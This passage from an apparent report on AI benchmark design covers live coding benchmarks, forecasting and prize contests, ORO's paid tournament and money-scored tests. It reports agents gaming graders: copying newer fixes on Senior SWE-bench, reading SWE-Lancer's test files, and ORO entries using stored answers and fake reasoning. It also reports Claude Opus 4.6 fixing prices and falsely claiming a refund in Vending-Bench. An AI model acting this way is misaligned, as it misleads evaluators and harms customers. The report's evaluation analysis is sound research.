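(*A* on old tasks − *A* on new tasks) − (*B* on old tasks − *B* on new tasks)

If model A's score falls from 50% to 40% on the new tasks and model B's falls from 35% to 30%, the new tasks are probably harder, and the remaining 5 points of A's drop are a rough estimate of contamination. But with about 100 tasks per batch, a 5-point effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. In *SWE-rebench*, GPT-4.1 was the only one of 13 models whose score dropped noticeably between the January and March–April 2025 tasks, from 31.1% to 26.7%, and a drop of that size on so few tasks isn't strong evidence of either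 contamination or harder tasks.

### SWE-rebench in 2026

By February 2026, scores on new tasks were much higher. Claude Opus 4.6 led SWE-rebench with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4%, and the top ten systems were within 5.3 points of each other. The leaderboard lists a standard error of 0.66 points for Opus 4.6, but this measures only variation between runs on the same 57 tasks. A different sample of 57 tasks would typically move the score by about 6 points.

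Live benchmarks have to balance how fresh their tasks are against how many they include. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that Nebius has since moved from monthly batches to larger ones, beginning with 110 tasks from March, April and part of May. The WinCentral gives GPT-5.5's later SWE-rebench results as 58.9% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the highest. It also reports that GPT-5.5 solved 51 tasks in all five runs, up from 39 for GPT-5.4, although the number solved at least once barely changed. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's public dataset had 860 tasks by June.

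These scores are far below Claude Opus 5's 97% on an archived SWE-bench Verified leaderboard from September 2026, but the gap doesn't measure contamination either, because both the models and the tasks differ.

### Terminal-Bench as maintained software

Terminal-Bench's maintainers are trying to renew the benchmark by continually revising its tasks. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Terminal-Bench*, some of the people behind the benchmark had previously worked on the K Prize, a $1 million contest built around a continually updated version of SWE-bench. In *Continuous Benchmarks*, the maintainers argue that builders usually publish a benchmark, leave its faults unfixed, and abandon it once models have solved the working tasks. They propose treating benchmarks like software, with early releases, public bug reports and frequent updates.

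Each change to a task must pass a series of checks. A stored solution must get full marks, and an agent that does nothing must get none. Capable agents then try the task honestly, and another agent tries to cheat. The maintainers also look for task faults by reading the traces people submit to the leaderboard, because new agents find valid solutions and shortcuts nobody anticipated. When the maintainers find a new kind of fault, they add a check for it.

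When only a grader has changed, the maintainers regrade stored work, which saves a lot of computing. But version 4.0 required new runs because it gave every task an eight-hour time limit.

Updates so far have done more to fix existing tasks than to add new ones. Snorkel AI lists 80 tasks in the first release of May 2025, 89 in version 2.0 that November, and the same number in version 2.1, which fixed 28 of them. Version 3.0 replaced the set with 74 harder tasks in July 2026. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks in August without adding any, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the same 66 tasks in version 4.1. Fixing tasks makes scores more accurate, but only new tasks can stop models from learning the tasks from their training data.

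Harder tasks help separate models. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0. When version 3.0 launched, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 34.4%. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led version 4.0 with 64.8%, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*.

Part of the difference between those two scores could come from the revisions. Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, including two that every model in the latest generation solved every time. Removing such tasks lowers scores. For example, an agent that solved 25 of 74 tasks would drop from 33.8% to 31.9% if two of its solved tasks were removed. Longer time limits and repairs to faulty tasks raise scores.

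### Questions about the future

The answer to a SWE-bench-Live or SWE-rebench task is already public when an agent attempts it, because both benchmarks build their tasks from finished fixes. Forecasting benchmarks avoid this by asking about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, launched in 2024, regularly produces new questions from prediction markets and public data. A typical question is whether a price or an economic statistic will be higher on a certain date. FutureX, launched in 2025, adds questions daily and is designed for agents that search the web. The organisers store each agent's forecast and grade it once they know the outcome. If they close each question before anyone knows the outcome, the answer can't appear in training data or web search results.

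A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An agent that forecasts 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. An agent that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

These benchmarks can still give an agent credit for an ability it doesn't have. If a prediction market covers a benchmark question, the agent can look up the market's probability and submit that. This is sensible behaviour for an assistant, but the score then mostly measures the market's forecasting ability. Organisers can account for this by reporting how much each agent improves on the market's probability.

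Luck also affects scores more on forecasting benchmarks than on programming ones. A good forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to an event that happens, and a single election or market crash can decide dozens of questions. 500 forecasting questions may therefore provide far less independent evidence than 500 programming tasks. Results also take longer, because a question about an event a year away can't be graded until then.

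Some questions are much easier than others, so an average Brier score depends on which ones an agent answered. ForecastBench corrects for this by estimating the difficulty of each question from the errors of all the forecasters who answered it. In simplified form, it treats the error of forecaster *i* on question *j* as

error = *a*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ + chance

where *a*ᵢ is the forecaster's general tendency to make errors and *d*ⱼ is the question's difficulty. Comparing forecasters by *a*ᵢ stops those who happened to get easy questions from looking better than they are. The method requires enough overlap between forecasters to estimate the difficulties.

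### Comparing a score from March with one from June

All live benchmarks make it hard to compare scores from different dates. If model A scores 55% in March and model B scores 62% in June on entirely different tasks, B may be better, or the June tasks may be easier. Researchers can't tell which unless both tests include some of the same tasks or models.

Suppose a third model, R, took both and scored 50% in March and 60% in June. The June tasks were apparently easier, and A beat R by 5 points while B beat it by only 2. Points aren't quite the right unit, because a gain of 5 points means more near 95% than near 50%. A common solution is to use log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and assume that

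log-odds of solving a task = model's ability − task's difficulty

If we assume for simplicity that the tasks within each month are equally difficult, A's ability is 0.20 above R's and B's is 0.08 above R's. On this evidence, A is the better model despite its lower score.

SWE-rebench has real data of this kind. AI-Radar and the leaderboard give results for the same systems in January and February 2026.

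| System | January, 48 tasks (%) | February, 57 tasks (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7 | 65.3 | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0 | 64.4 | +13.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8 | 57.4 | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1 | 62.8 | +20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0 | 54.4 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6 | 54.6 | +15.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 | 58.5 | +20.6 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 52.9 | 58.4 | +5.5 |

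The models' scores rose by 13 to 21 points in a month because the tasks were different and Nebius had changed the benchmark's setup. It removed the worked examples from its prompts, dropped the limit of 80 steps per task, and told agents the names of some functions that the tests call.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 60.7% in February, which is equivalent to about 45% in January if we use the seven models in Nebius's own harness to link the two months. The estimate ranges from 40% to 47% depending on which of the seven we use, because the change didn't affect them all equally. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking was 5.9 points ahead of Kimi K2.5 in January and 1.1 points behind in February.

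Much of the general rise in scores may have come from the harness changes. Claude Code runs in its own harness, so the new prompts and the removal of the step limit didn't affect it, and its score rose only slightly. If the February tasks had been much easier, we would expect its score to rise about as much as the others'. This is far from certain with about 50 tasks a month, and Nebius notes that Claude Code sometimes stops to ask a question and so fails to produce a patch. Running the same model on the same tasks with both versions of the harness would be a cleaner test.

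Organisers can also link two tests with anchor tasks, which appear in both. If only model A took one test and only model B took the other, they can be compared only on the anchors, since nobody knows how B would have done on A's other tasks. The comparison needs quite a lot of anchors. If the two models get different results on a fifth of them, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 8 points with 30 anchors and about 2.6 points with 300.

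The anchors have to be either new to both models or secret. If they became public in March, B may have learned them by June. In that case, its score on them will overstate both its ability and the difficulty of the other June tasks. Organisers can look for anchors that suddenly become easier than other tasks of similar difficulty, but this won't detect a model that has learned all the anchors.

An open model, whose weights anyone can download, is a better link in this respect. It can't learn the June tasks because its weights don't change, and its developer can't withdraw it. But it falls behind newer models, and once it solves almost none of the new tasks, its score can no longer show whether they have become harder. The organisers then need a chain of newer reference models that overlap in time, and each link adds its own error.

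The most reliable method is to run A again on the June tasks. SWE-rebench in effect requires this, because it scores only models that have run on tasks from the entire chosen period. But Nebius regularly stops testing older models, and by February the leaderboard listed 63 models without scores. Long-term comparisons therefore still depend on linking results from models that were never run on the same tasks.

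### Limits of new tasks

The February 2026 tasks were uncontaminated for models that had finished training by then, but any later model may have been trained on the fixes. A developer that quotes a score from a live benchmark therefore also needs to give the dates of the tasks.

A task can also be too new to appear in a model's training data and still have an answer online. Agents on Senior SWE-bench, for example, consistently copied fixes from newer releases of the software they were supposed to repair, and Snorkel AI reports that the benchmark dropped five tasks from its score. Builders might prevent this by keeping RepoLaunch's filter for package versions on during the test, so that agents could still install software but not a release that postdates the bug.

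SWE-rebench turns off the built-in web search in Claude Code and Codex. Junie has no such setting, so Nebius checked that Junie's runs didn't rely on web searches beyond the task's original GitHub repository. That exception is important because the maintainers published the fix in that repository.

Adding new tasks doesn't fix a weak grader, because the pipeline that produces the tasks will keep reproducing the grader's faults. SWE-rebench had been running for months before Nebius began giving agents the function names that some tests require. Until then, each batch could contain tasks whose tests rejected valid solutions for not using a name the agent had no way to know. In the October 2025 batch, 27.5% of the tasks went unsolved by every model in all five attempts. Some of these were probably just difficult, but nobody can tell how many were broken without a human review.

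New tasks, like hidden ones, don't stop developers from training on similar tasks. Nebius publishes tens of thousands of such tasks, made by much the same process as those on its leaderboard. A model trained on them may get better at repairing software, or only at guessing what this kind of test will check. Either would raise its score on new tasks made the same way.

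## Benchmarks that put money at stake

Some benchmark organisers pay people for good scores. They pay the winners of a prize contest once, after a deadline, but in a continuous tournament they keep paying whoever is in the lead. Others pay nobody but express the score in money, for example as the price of the freelance jobs an agent completed or the profit of a business it ran.

Payment attracts competitors who would otherwise have little reason to take part. It also lets organisers set conditions that AI companies rarely accept, such as offline runs and published code. But it rewards anyone who finds a way to score well without doing the task.

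### The K Prize

Live benchmarks use tasks newer than the models. The K Prize went further and collected its test only after entries had closed. Konwinski (2024), a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, announced the prize in *Konwinski Prize*, offering $1 million for the first open-source AI to score above 90% on a new version of SWE-bench. He wondered how the SWE-bench leaderboard would change if the test set weren't public. According to *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*, the organisers built the test from GitHub issues flagged after the entry deadline of March 12, 2025.

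Nobody knew the test questions when competitors submitted their entries, so no entry could contain stored answers and the organisers had nothing to leak. Competitors also couldn't tune their agents to the final scores. Entries ran offline, so an agent couldn't look up a fix during the test.

The design does not protect against unfair tests, because the organisers adapted SWE-bench's collection method. It also leaves a small loophole, because competitors could still open and fix issues on GitHub while the organisers were collecting them. Organisers can close it by using only large, established projects and excluding any issue or fix that a competitor wrote.

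*K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) counted 616 teams. The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% of the tasks and received $50,000. ITC.ua's *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%* contrasted this with the best SWE-bench scores of the time, 75% on Verified and 34% on the full set. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* attributed the 7.5% score more broadly to "top AI models".

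That is wrong, because the top models weren't in the contest. Konwinski accepted only open models, and the limits on computing power favoured small ones. The leading entries on SWE-bench could use large commercial models with no such limits. Human reviewers had also removed many unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and some models had probably seen its answers in training.

Open models from the same period are a better comparison. On SWE-rebench's new tasks from early 2025, Llama 3.3 70B and two Qwen2.5 models solved between 3.2% and 11.2%, a range that includes the K Prize winner's 7.5%. None of the three scored above 18.1% even on Verified, so most of the gap between 7.5% and 75% was probably due to the models, not the freshness of the tasks. The comparison is rough because K Prize teams built their own harnesses and faced different tasks.

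The $1 million prize was unlikely to attract the largest companies. Semafor's *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems* quotes a commenter who pointed out that an AI able to win it would be worth several orders of magnitude more. Konwinski said he wanted to get people to "stay up late" working on smaller models. In March 2025 he wrote that the next phase was in preparation, but no second round seems to have followed. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much closer open models have come to 90%.

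### ARC Prize 2026

The ARC Prize has run every year since 2024, on a larger scale. For 2026, it offered $2 million across three tracks: the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the ARC-AGI-3 games, and research papers. Kaggle runs the entries without internet access, which excludes any model available only through its developer's servers. Teams have to publish their code under a permissive licence before they receive their official private scores, so they must decide whether to share their method before they know if it won.

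ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for the first agent to score 100%, $75,000 for the best final scores, and $75,000 for teams that lead at two earlier dates and publish their work by then. Its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offers another $700,000 for work on the puzzles, with a target of 85%.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 8,466 teams made 98,208 entries across the two Kaggle contests, up from 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in the previous year's single contest (*ARC Prize 2025*). The best private score on the puzzles rose from 24% to Yi-Chia Chen's 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the games contest with 72.56%, and the $700,000 remains unclaimed. The best AI systems scored 0.26% on the games when they came out in March (ARC Prize, 2026).

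Offline entries were far behind commercial models in the K Prize, but here they came close.

| System on ARC-AGI-3 | Conditions | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tufa Labs' winning entry | Offline, on Kaggle's hardware | 72.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Foundation's standard harness | 81.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Foundation's standard harness | 70.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapter that carries its reasoning from move to move | 100 |
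| Gemini 4 Argon | Foundation's standard harness | 49.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Provider's adapter | 97.5 |

The foundation tests commercial models on a different set of hidden games, so small differences between the first row and the others mean little. The contest teams had also spent months building agents for this one kind of game. The result is good evidence that a specialised open system can do well on these games, but not that open models have caught up in general.

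Still, the amounts of computing differed greatly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. Frieder's (2026) *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours. Frieder's agents try short series of moves to test guesses about a game's rules, then save the confirmed rules in files. To fit the model onto the card, Frieder removed parts of it and stored much of the rest at very low numerical precision.

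The early prizes also made copying part of the contest. Tufa Labs won the first, in June, with an agent that explores each game by writing and running Python. In its announcement, ARC Prize told newcomers that the fastest way to start was to copy a template or one of the winning entries. Tufa Labs still won in December, even though it had published its method halfway through the contest.

### ORO's daily tournament

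Copying is a bigger problem when the leader is paid every day. Bittensor is a network that issues its own cryptocurrency, TAO, and shares it among many contests called subnets. Competitors, called miners, submit work, and validators score it. The company ORO runs a subnet for shopping agents, which have to find products that meet a customer's requirements.

*How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* (Schilbe), ORO's own account of the early weeks, describes how agents that did no shopping came to dominate the leaderboard. They scored more than 90% by matching each public task to a stored answer. Some contained only the word "Processing" where the grader checked for reasoning. ORO began scanning submissions for stored answers, and competitors then began disguising them.

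ORO then split the contest into two stages. Agents first qualify on public tasks by scoring close to the previous winner, so the threshold rises as agents improve. The qualifiers then race on hidden tasks of the same kinds, and the results determine who is paid. ORO also added a model judge that read each agent's record and multiplied the agent's score by between 0.3 and 1.0, depending on how genuine the reasoning looked.

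Schilbe reports that in the first three races, agents that qualified with good scores also did well on the hidden tasks, but gives no figures. ORO's *Changelog* is more informative because it records what the company later had to change.

| Aim | First measure | What ORO changed later |
|---|---|---|
| Make stored answers useless | Hidden race tasks | Made tasks from recent races much less likely to return |
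| Penalise fake reasoning | A rotating set of judge models | Kept one judge, after finding a bias of 25 to 29 points that made rankings depend on timing |
| Admit only strong agents | Threshold of 90% of the leader's score, later 97.5% | Went back to 90%, because the higher bar kept out competitive agents |
| Stop copying during a race | Similarity checks on submitted code | Withheld the agents' race records until the end |
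| Pick the best agent | One race of 30 tasks | Doubled the tasks, then averaged three races |

The first row matters most. Schilbe describes the race tasks as problems nobody has ever seen, but the later change implies that some had appeared in earlier races. A competitor with records of those races could have stored the answers.

The reasoning judge had a different weakness, because an agent can produce convincing reasoning without using it. *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) trained a small model on ORO's records after filtering out runs in which ordinary code did the searching and the language model only sorted results or narrated. Such a program may shop well, but a judge that rewards visible reasoning gives competitors a reason to add narration that doesn't help with the task. ORO has since replaced the benchmark, and the current rules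 in ORO's *Scoring* don't mention a reasoning judge. A task now scores 1 if the agent places the right order, or rightly declines, and follows any procedure the customer stated, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging three races reduced the effect of luck. If an agent's true success rate is 55%, its score has a standard error of 9 percentage points in a race of 30 tasks, 6 points with 60 tasks, and just under 4 points with 180. Under the old rule, the winner was probably often the luckiest of several good agents.

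ORO's grader also rejected correct answers. The company had to change it to accept British spellings, plural forms and differently labelled product details, and one trial of a fix recovered 75 wrongly rejected answers from ten races. Paid competitors have good reason to report such errors because they can lose income when the grader is wrong, which is an advantage over benchmarks where no one's income is at stake.

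Almost all of this evidence comes from people who benefit if the scheme looks successful. ORO has venture investors and sells simulated environments for training AI, and two of the three people who wrote the training paper work there. ORO's *Anthropic Exposed AI Commerce's Biggest Problem. We're Fixing It* says the contest drew more than 2,000 submissions in five weeks, paid out over $100,000, and produced agents that beat GPT-5.4 by 15 points. The last claim compares agents built for one benchmark with a general model, so it doesn't show that those agents would be better at shopping elsewhere. ORO's admissions are more credible than its claims of success, since it had little to gain from reporting that the contest's leading entrants had cheated.

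Ridges, another Bittensor subnet, runs a similar contest for programming agents and also pays mainly the leader. Its tasks are harder to protect from gaming because it has relied on public benchmarks such as SWE-bench, whose fixes anyone can download, whereas ORO can generate new customers, products and prices in its simulator. To get the same protection as a hidden race, Ridges would need newly written tasks or tasks based on fixes published after entries close. Its operators also report most of its results.

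### When cheating pays

Schilbe argues that competitors will cheat whenever cheating has a higher expected value than honest work. A simple model shows what this implies. Let *V* be the prize, *c* the cost of building a cheating entry, *e* the chance that it escapes detection, and *w* the chance that it then wins. The expected gain is

*e* × *w* × *V* − *c*

Suppose the prize is 10,000, cheating costs 200, and a cheating entry escapes detection 80% of the time. If the tasks are public and an undetected cheat wins half the time, cheating earns an average of 0.8 × 0.5 × 10,000 − 200, or 3,800. If hidden tasks cut that chance of winning to 1%, cheating loses 120 on average. These numbers are illustrative, but changing them one at a time shows which defences matter.

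| Contest | Escapes detection | Then wins | Prize | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tasks | 80% | 50% | 10,000 | 3,800 |
| Public tasks, much better detection | 20% | 50% | 10,000 | 800 |
| Hidden tasks | 80% | 1% | 10,000 | −120 |
| Hidden tasks, larger prize | 80% | 1% | 100,000 | 600 |

Detection alone would have to catch more than 96% of cheats to make cheating unprofitable on public tasks. Hidden tasks discourage cheating more effectively, even with the original, poor detection, but if the prize is ten times larger, a 1% chance of winning is enough to make cheating profitable again. An organiser who raises the prize therefore has to strengthen the defences too.

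Hidden tasks reduce *w* only for cheats that depend on knowing the tasks. A cheat that forges its results still wins half the time.

Penalties have limited effect when few cheats are caught or when cheats can open new accounts. If the tasks are public and the organiser catches only 20% of cheats, a deposit forfeited by those caught would have to exceed 19,000, nearly twice the prize, to cancel the gain of 3,800. ORO bans accounts that submit stored answers, but a cheat who can open another account loses little more than the cost of a new registration.

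Cheating also lowers the expected return on honest work. Suppose an honest entry costs 600 to build and has a 10% chance of winning the 10,000 prize, for an expected gain of 400. If cheats take half of the prizes, the honest chance falls to 5% and the entry loses 100 on average. Honest competitors then have a reason to leave, and if they do, the leaderboard becomes an even worse measure of ability.

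Daily payment makes the problem worse, because a cheat can learn from each failure and try again. ORO allows one submission every 18 hours per account and caps the model bill at $2 for a qualifying run and $5 for a race run. These low costs let amateurs take part, but they also make it cheap to test what the checks will miss.

### Collusion and copying

The model assumes an honest judge, but on an open network the judges may benefit from a particular result. Schilbe acknowledges that validators can collude with miners. A validator could report a false score for a friend's agent or leak the hidden tasks.

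False scores are the easier problem. If four validators correctly score an agent at 50% and a fifth reports 100%, the average rises to 60% but the median stays at 50%. ORO uses the average, but it publishes each validator's score for each agent, so outsiders can spot a validator whose scores differ from the rest. This works only if most validators are honest.

Cheating with leaked tasks is harder to detect, because the agent's answers are correct. Timing is the best defence. ORO stops competitors from switching to another version of their agent during a race, so tasks that leak after the race starts are useful only if they are reused later. The K Prize's rule is stronger, because there was no test to leak before the deadline.

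On Bittensor, a validator's influence over payments also depends on its stake, the amount of cryptocurrency committed to it. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed the records of all 64 subnets then active and found that stake determined rewards far more than quality did. They work at FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, so they aren't neutral either, and their figures cover the whole network, not ORO in particular. But if payment depends more on wealth than on results, the money loses its value as an incentive to build better agents.

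Publishing an agent's code lets outsiders inspect it for cheating, but it also lets competitors copy it. ORO's *FAQ* says the company publishes the top agent's code as soon as it takes the lead, and other agents' code five days after submission. In one recent race the leader received about 93% of the payments, so a copy that scored slightly higher by luck could take nearly all of the original developer's income.

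ORO therefore requires a challenger to win by a margin. In one version of the rules, the margin was about one task, or 1.7 points, in a race of 60 tasks. Suppose a copy has the same ability as the leader, and chance gives them different results on 5% of 180 tasks. The copy would still win by more than that margin about one time in six. Entering several copies under different names raises the chance that one succeeds. ORO reduces this risk by counting a new version's missing races as average, so a copy has to do well for longer before it can lead. A larger margin would protect the original developer better, but it would also delay payment for small, real improvements.

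The ARC Prize can encourage copying because it pays for early publication and holds its final test months later. A competitor who copies the June winner's entry has to improve on it by November, when the June winner will have improved it too. In a daily tournament, a copy can start earning money before the original developer has time to respond.

### Benchmarks scored in money

Other benchmarks use money to make a score easier to interpret. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer consists of 1,488 freelance programming jobs with a combined price of $1 million, and its main score is the total price of the jobs an agent completes. In the Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, agents attempt 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as design and video, and people judge whether a client would accept the result. For OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare an agent's documents with those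 of an experienced human, without knowing which is which. Vending-Bench, from the startup Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending machine business.

| Benchmark | What the score counts | Result when released |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Price of the jobs completed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: about $403,000 |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of projects a client would accept | Best agent: 2.5% |
| GDPval | Share of products at least as good as the professional's | Claude Opus 4.1: about 48% |
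| Vending-Bench | Money and stock at the end, from a $500 start | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: about $2,200 on average |

All four results date from 2025 and are weak evidence about today's agents. By December 2025, OpenAI was already reporting about 71% on GDPval for GPT-5.2, but EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

SWE-Lancer's $403,000 figure for Claude is the total that clients had paid people for the same jobs, not money paid to Claude. An agent that could do all the jobs would soon lower the price of such work. The total is also only as reliable as the grader. Zhu and colleagues found that agents had access to SWE-Lancer's test files, so an agent could have been credited with the full $1 million without completing a job.

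Weighting tasks by price makes a score less precise as well. Imagine a benchmark with 90 jobs worth $250 each and 10 worth $8,000 each. The ten expensive jobs make up 78% of the total. If *p* is the price of a job, the number of equally priced jobs that would give the same precision is

(sum of *p*)² / (sum of *p*²)

which is about 16 here, although the benchmark has 100 jobs. One broken test on an expensive job costs an agent as much as 32 failures on cheap ones. SWE-Lancer's jobs range from $50 to $32,000, so builders should check the expensive ones most carefully and report the plain share of jobs solved next to the dollar total.

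The Remote Labor Index and GDPval avoid most attacks on scoring code because people assess the work. The Remote Labor Index sets the clearer standard because reviewers judge whether a client could use the result. A high GDPval score means only that reviewers often preferred the agent's document. It doesn't include the cost of checking the work or of the occasional serious mistake.

Vending-Bench measures a longer chain of decisions, including what to stock, what to charge and how to deal with suppliers. Because it scores agents by their bank balance, they can gain from misconduct that the simulator doesn't punish. When Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a later version in February 2026, the agent agreed on prices with competitors and falsely told a customer it had sent a refund. In a real business, either could lead to lawsuits or lost customers. A builder could fix this by deducting unpaid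 refunds from the final balance and penalizing illegal agreements.

### Why trading contests mostly measure luck

A live trading contest seems to avoid nearly every problem with benchmarks. Tomorrow's prices aren't in any training data, and there is no answer key to steal or grader to persuade. In Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1 in late 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money for about 17 days. Qwen3 Max finished up about 22%, while GPT-5 lost more than 60%.

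The trouble is that returns vary so much by chance. The Sharpe ratio measures a trader's average yearly return, above what a safe investment would pay, divided by the standard deviation of the yearly returns. Over a number of years, the uncertainty in the average shrinks with the square root of that number. The usual test statistic for whether the trader has any skill is therefore

*t* = Sharpe ratio × √years

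Researchers commonly want *t* to be at least 2 before they rule out luck. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good by professional standards, needs about four years to reach that. Even then, 2 is only the expected value of *t*, so the strategy would fall short about half the time.

After 17 days, the same strategy has an expected *t* of 0.22. It would beat an equally risky trader with no skill only about 56% of the time, assuming their results are independent. A strategy would need a Sharpe ratio above 9 to reach an expected *t* of 2 in that time.

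Picking out the winner afterwards also exaggerates its apparent skill. Among six traders with no skill, the best will on average be 1.27 standard deviations above zero. Over 17 days, that corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of almost 6. Qwen's win is therefore very weak evidence that it trades better than the others.

Large losses can be more informative, since frequent trading fees and heavy borrowing reliably hurt a trader. A short contest can show that an agent loses mainly through fees, but only if the organisers report fees and borrowing separately, because the final balance combines their effects with luck.

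Running many copies of the same model averages out the randomness in its decisions, but all the copies face the same market, so one price crash can ruin them all. More frequent measurement doesn't help much either, because a year of hourly returns still covers only one year of market conditions. Organisers could learn more by also asking each agent for probabilities on many unrelated events and scoring those, as forecasting benchmarks do.

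### What organisers get for the money

Payment gives competitors more reason to exploit a benchmark's weakest part. ORO's tasks were public and its rewards were real, and its leaders turned to stored answers within weeks. The K Prize and the ARC Prize offered far more money for a single result, but they ran entries offline on tests the competitors couldn't see, and neither has reported a comparable wave of cheating. The contests differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that hidden tests made the difference, but it fits the payoff model, in which the size of the prize matters less than the chance that cheating will win it.

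Leaderboards that pay no prize also create this pressure. First place can be worth much more than $1 million to an AI company in publicity and sales, and the company usually controls the harness and decides which results to publish. A prize contest may offer a smaller reward, but its organiser runs the entries and can require everyone to publish their code. This control is the main benefit of offering a prize. If the organiser leaves the tasks public or lets interested parties do the scoring, the prize makes cheating more profitable without benefiting the organiser.

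## How agent scores compare with static tests and real work

Static tests offer fewer ways to game a score than agent benchmarks do, and they usually cost far less to run. Agent benchmarks are worth running only if their scores provide information that cheaper tests don't and that information applies to real work.

### Rankings on the two kinds of test

Benchmarks of all kinds tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 across categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75%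 of the variation. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability, using models that took several of them to estimate how hard each benchmark is.

Some of this agreement only reflects how far apart the models' release dates are. Epoch's data for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Tests would probably agree much less about models released around the same time, which are the ones people usually choose between.

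Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then does the same for the variation that remains. The first sum, the common factor, gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for about half of the variation. The second, which is only borderline distinguishable from noise, gives positive weights to agent benchmarks such as OSWorld and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models scored highest on this second sum and OpenAI's models lowest, hence the title.

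A similar split appeared among the leading models of late 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall on Epoch's index, at 166, with Claude Fable 5.1 second at 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164.

Studies that directly compare static and agent benchmarks have reached very different results. *APTBench* (2025) found weak and mostly negative correlations between general tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The models may have had such similar scores on the older tests that small differences decided their order, which is more plausible than mathematical skill making a model a worse agent. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also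 found weak correlations between tests of reading long documents and four kinds of agent work, but it had only ten models.

*AgentVQA* (2026), a visual question-answering benchmark built around agents' skills, had rank correlations of 0.67, 0.59 and 0.44 with three general static tests. But its spatial planning questions ranked 12 models similarly to SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark, with a correlation of 0.895. A test's content may therefore affect model rankings more than whether the test is interactive.

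In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) searched about 60,000 questions from 19 static benchmarks for those that best predict agent scores. For each agent benchmark, they chose a small set, such as 100 questions, on which models' results closely tracked their agent scores. They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's agent score from its answers, and tested it on a model they had left out. Across 14 models and four agent benchmarks, the predictions were off by less than 4 points on average. The method ranked about 85% of pairs of models correctly, for less than 1% of the cost of running the agents.

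Most of the pairs it got wrong probably had close scores, which makes them the hardest to choose between. The method also reproduces any fault in the scores it predicts, so if leaked fixes inflated some models' SWE-bench scores, its predictions would be inflated too. Once developers know which 100 questions count, they can also train on them and raise the predicted score without improving the agent.

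Correlations from so few models can change a lot as more are added. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, the correlation between one safety measure and MMLU fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20. The correlation between two safety measures went from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18.

### How quickly FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated

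FrontierMath Tier 4 was one of the hardest static tests when it came out. Its authors, mostly mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent several weeks turning research into a problem whose answer a program can check. Models may run Python while they work, so the test isn't purely static, but each problem has one final answer. In July 2025 the best score was about 5%, and Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no model had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

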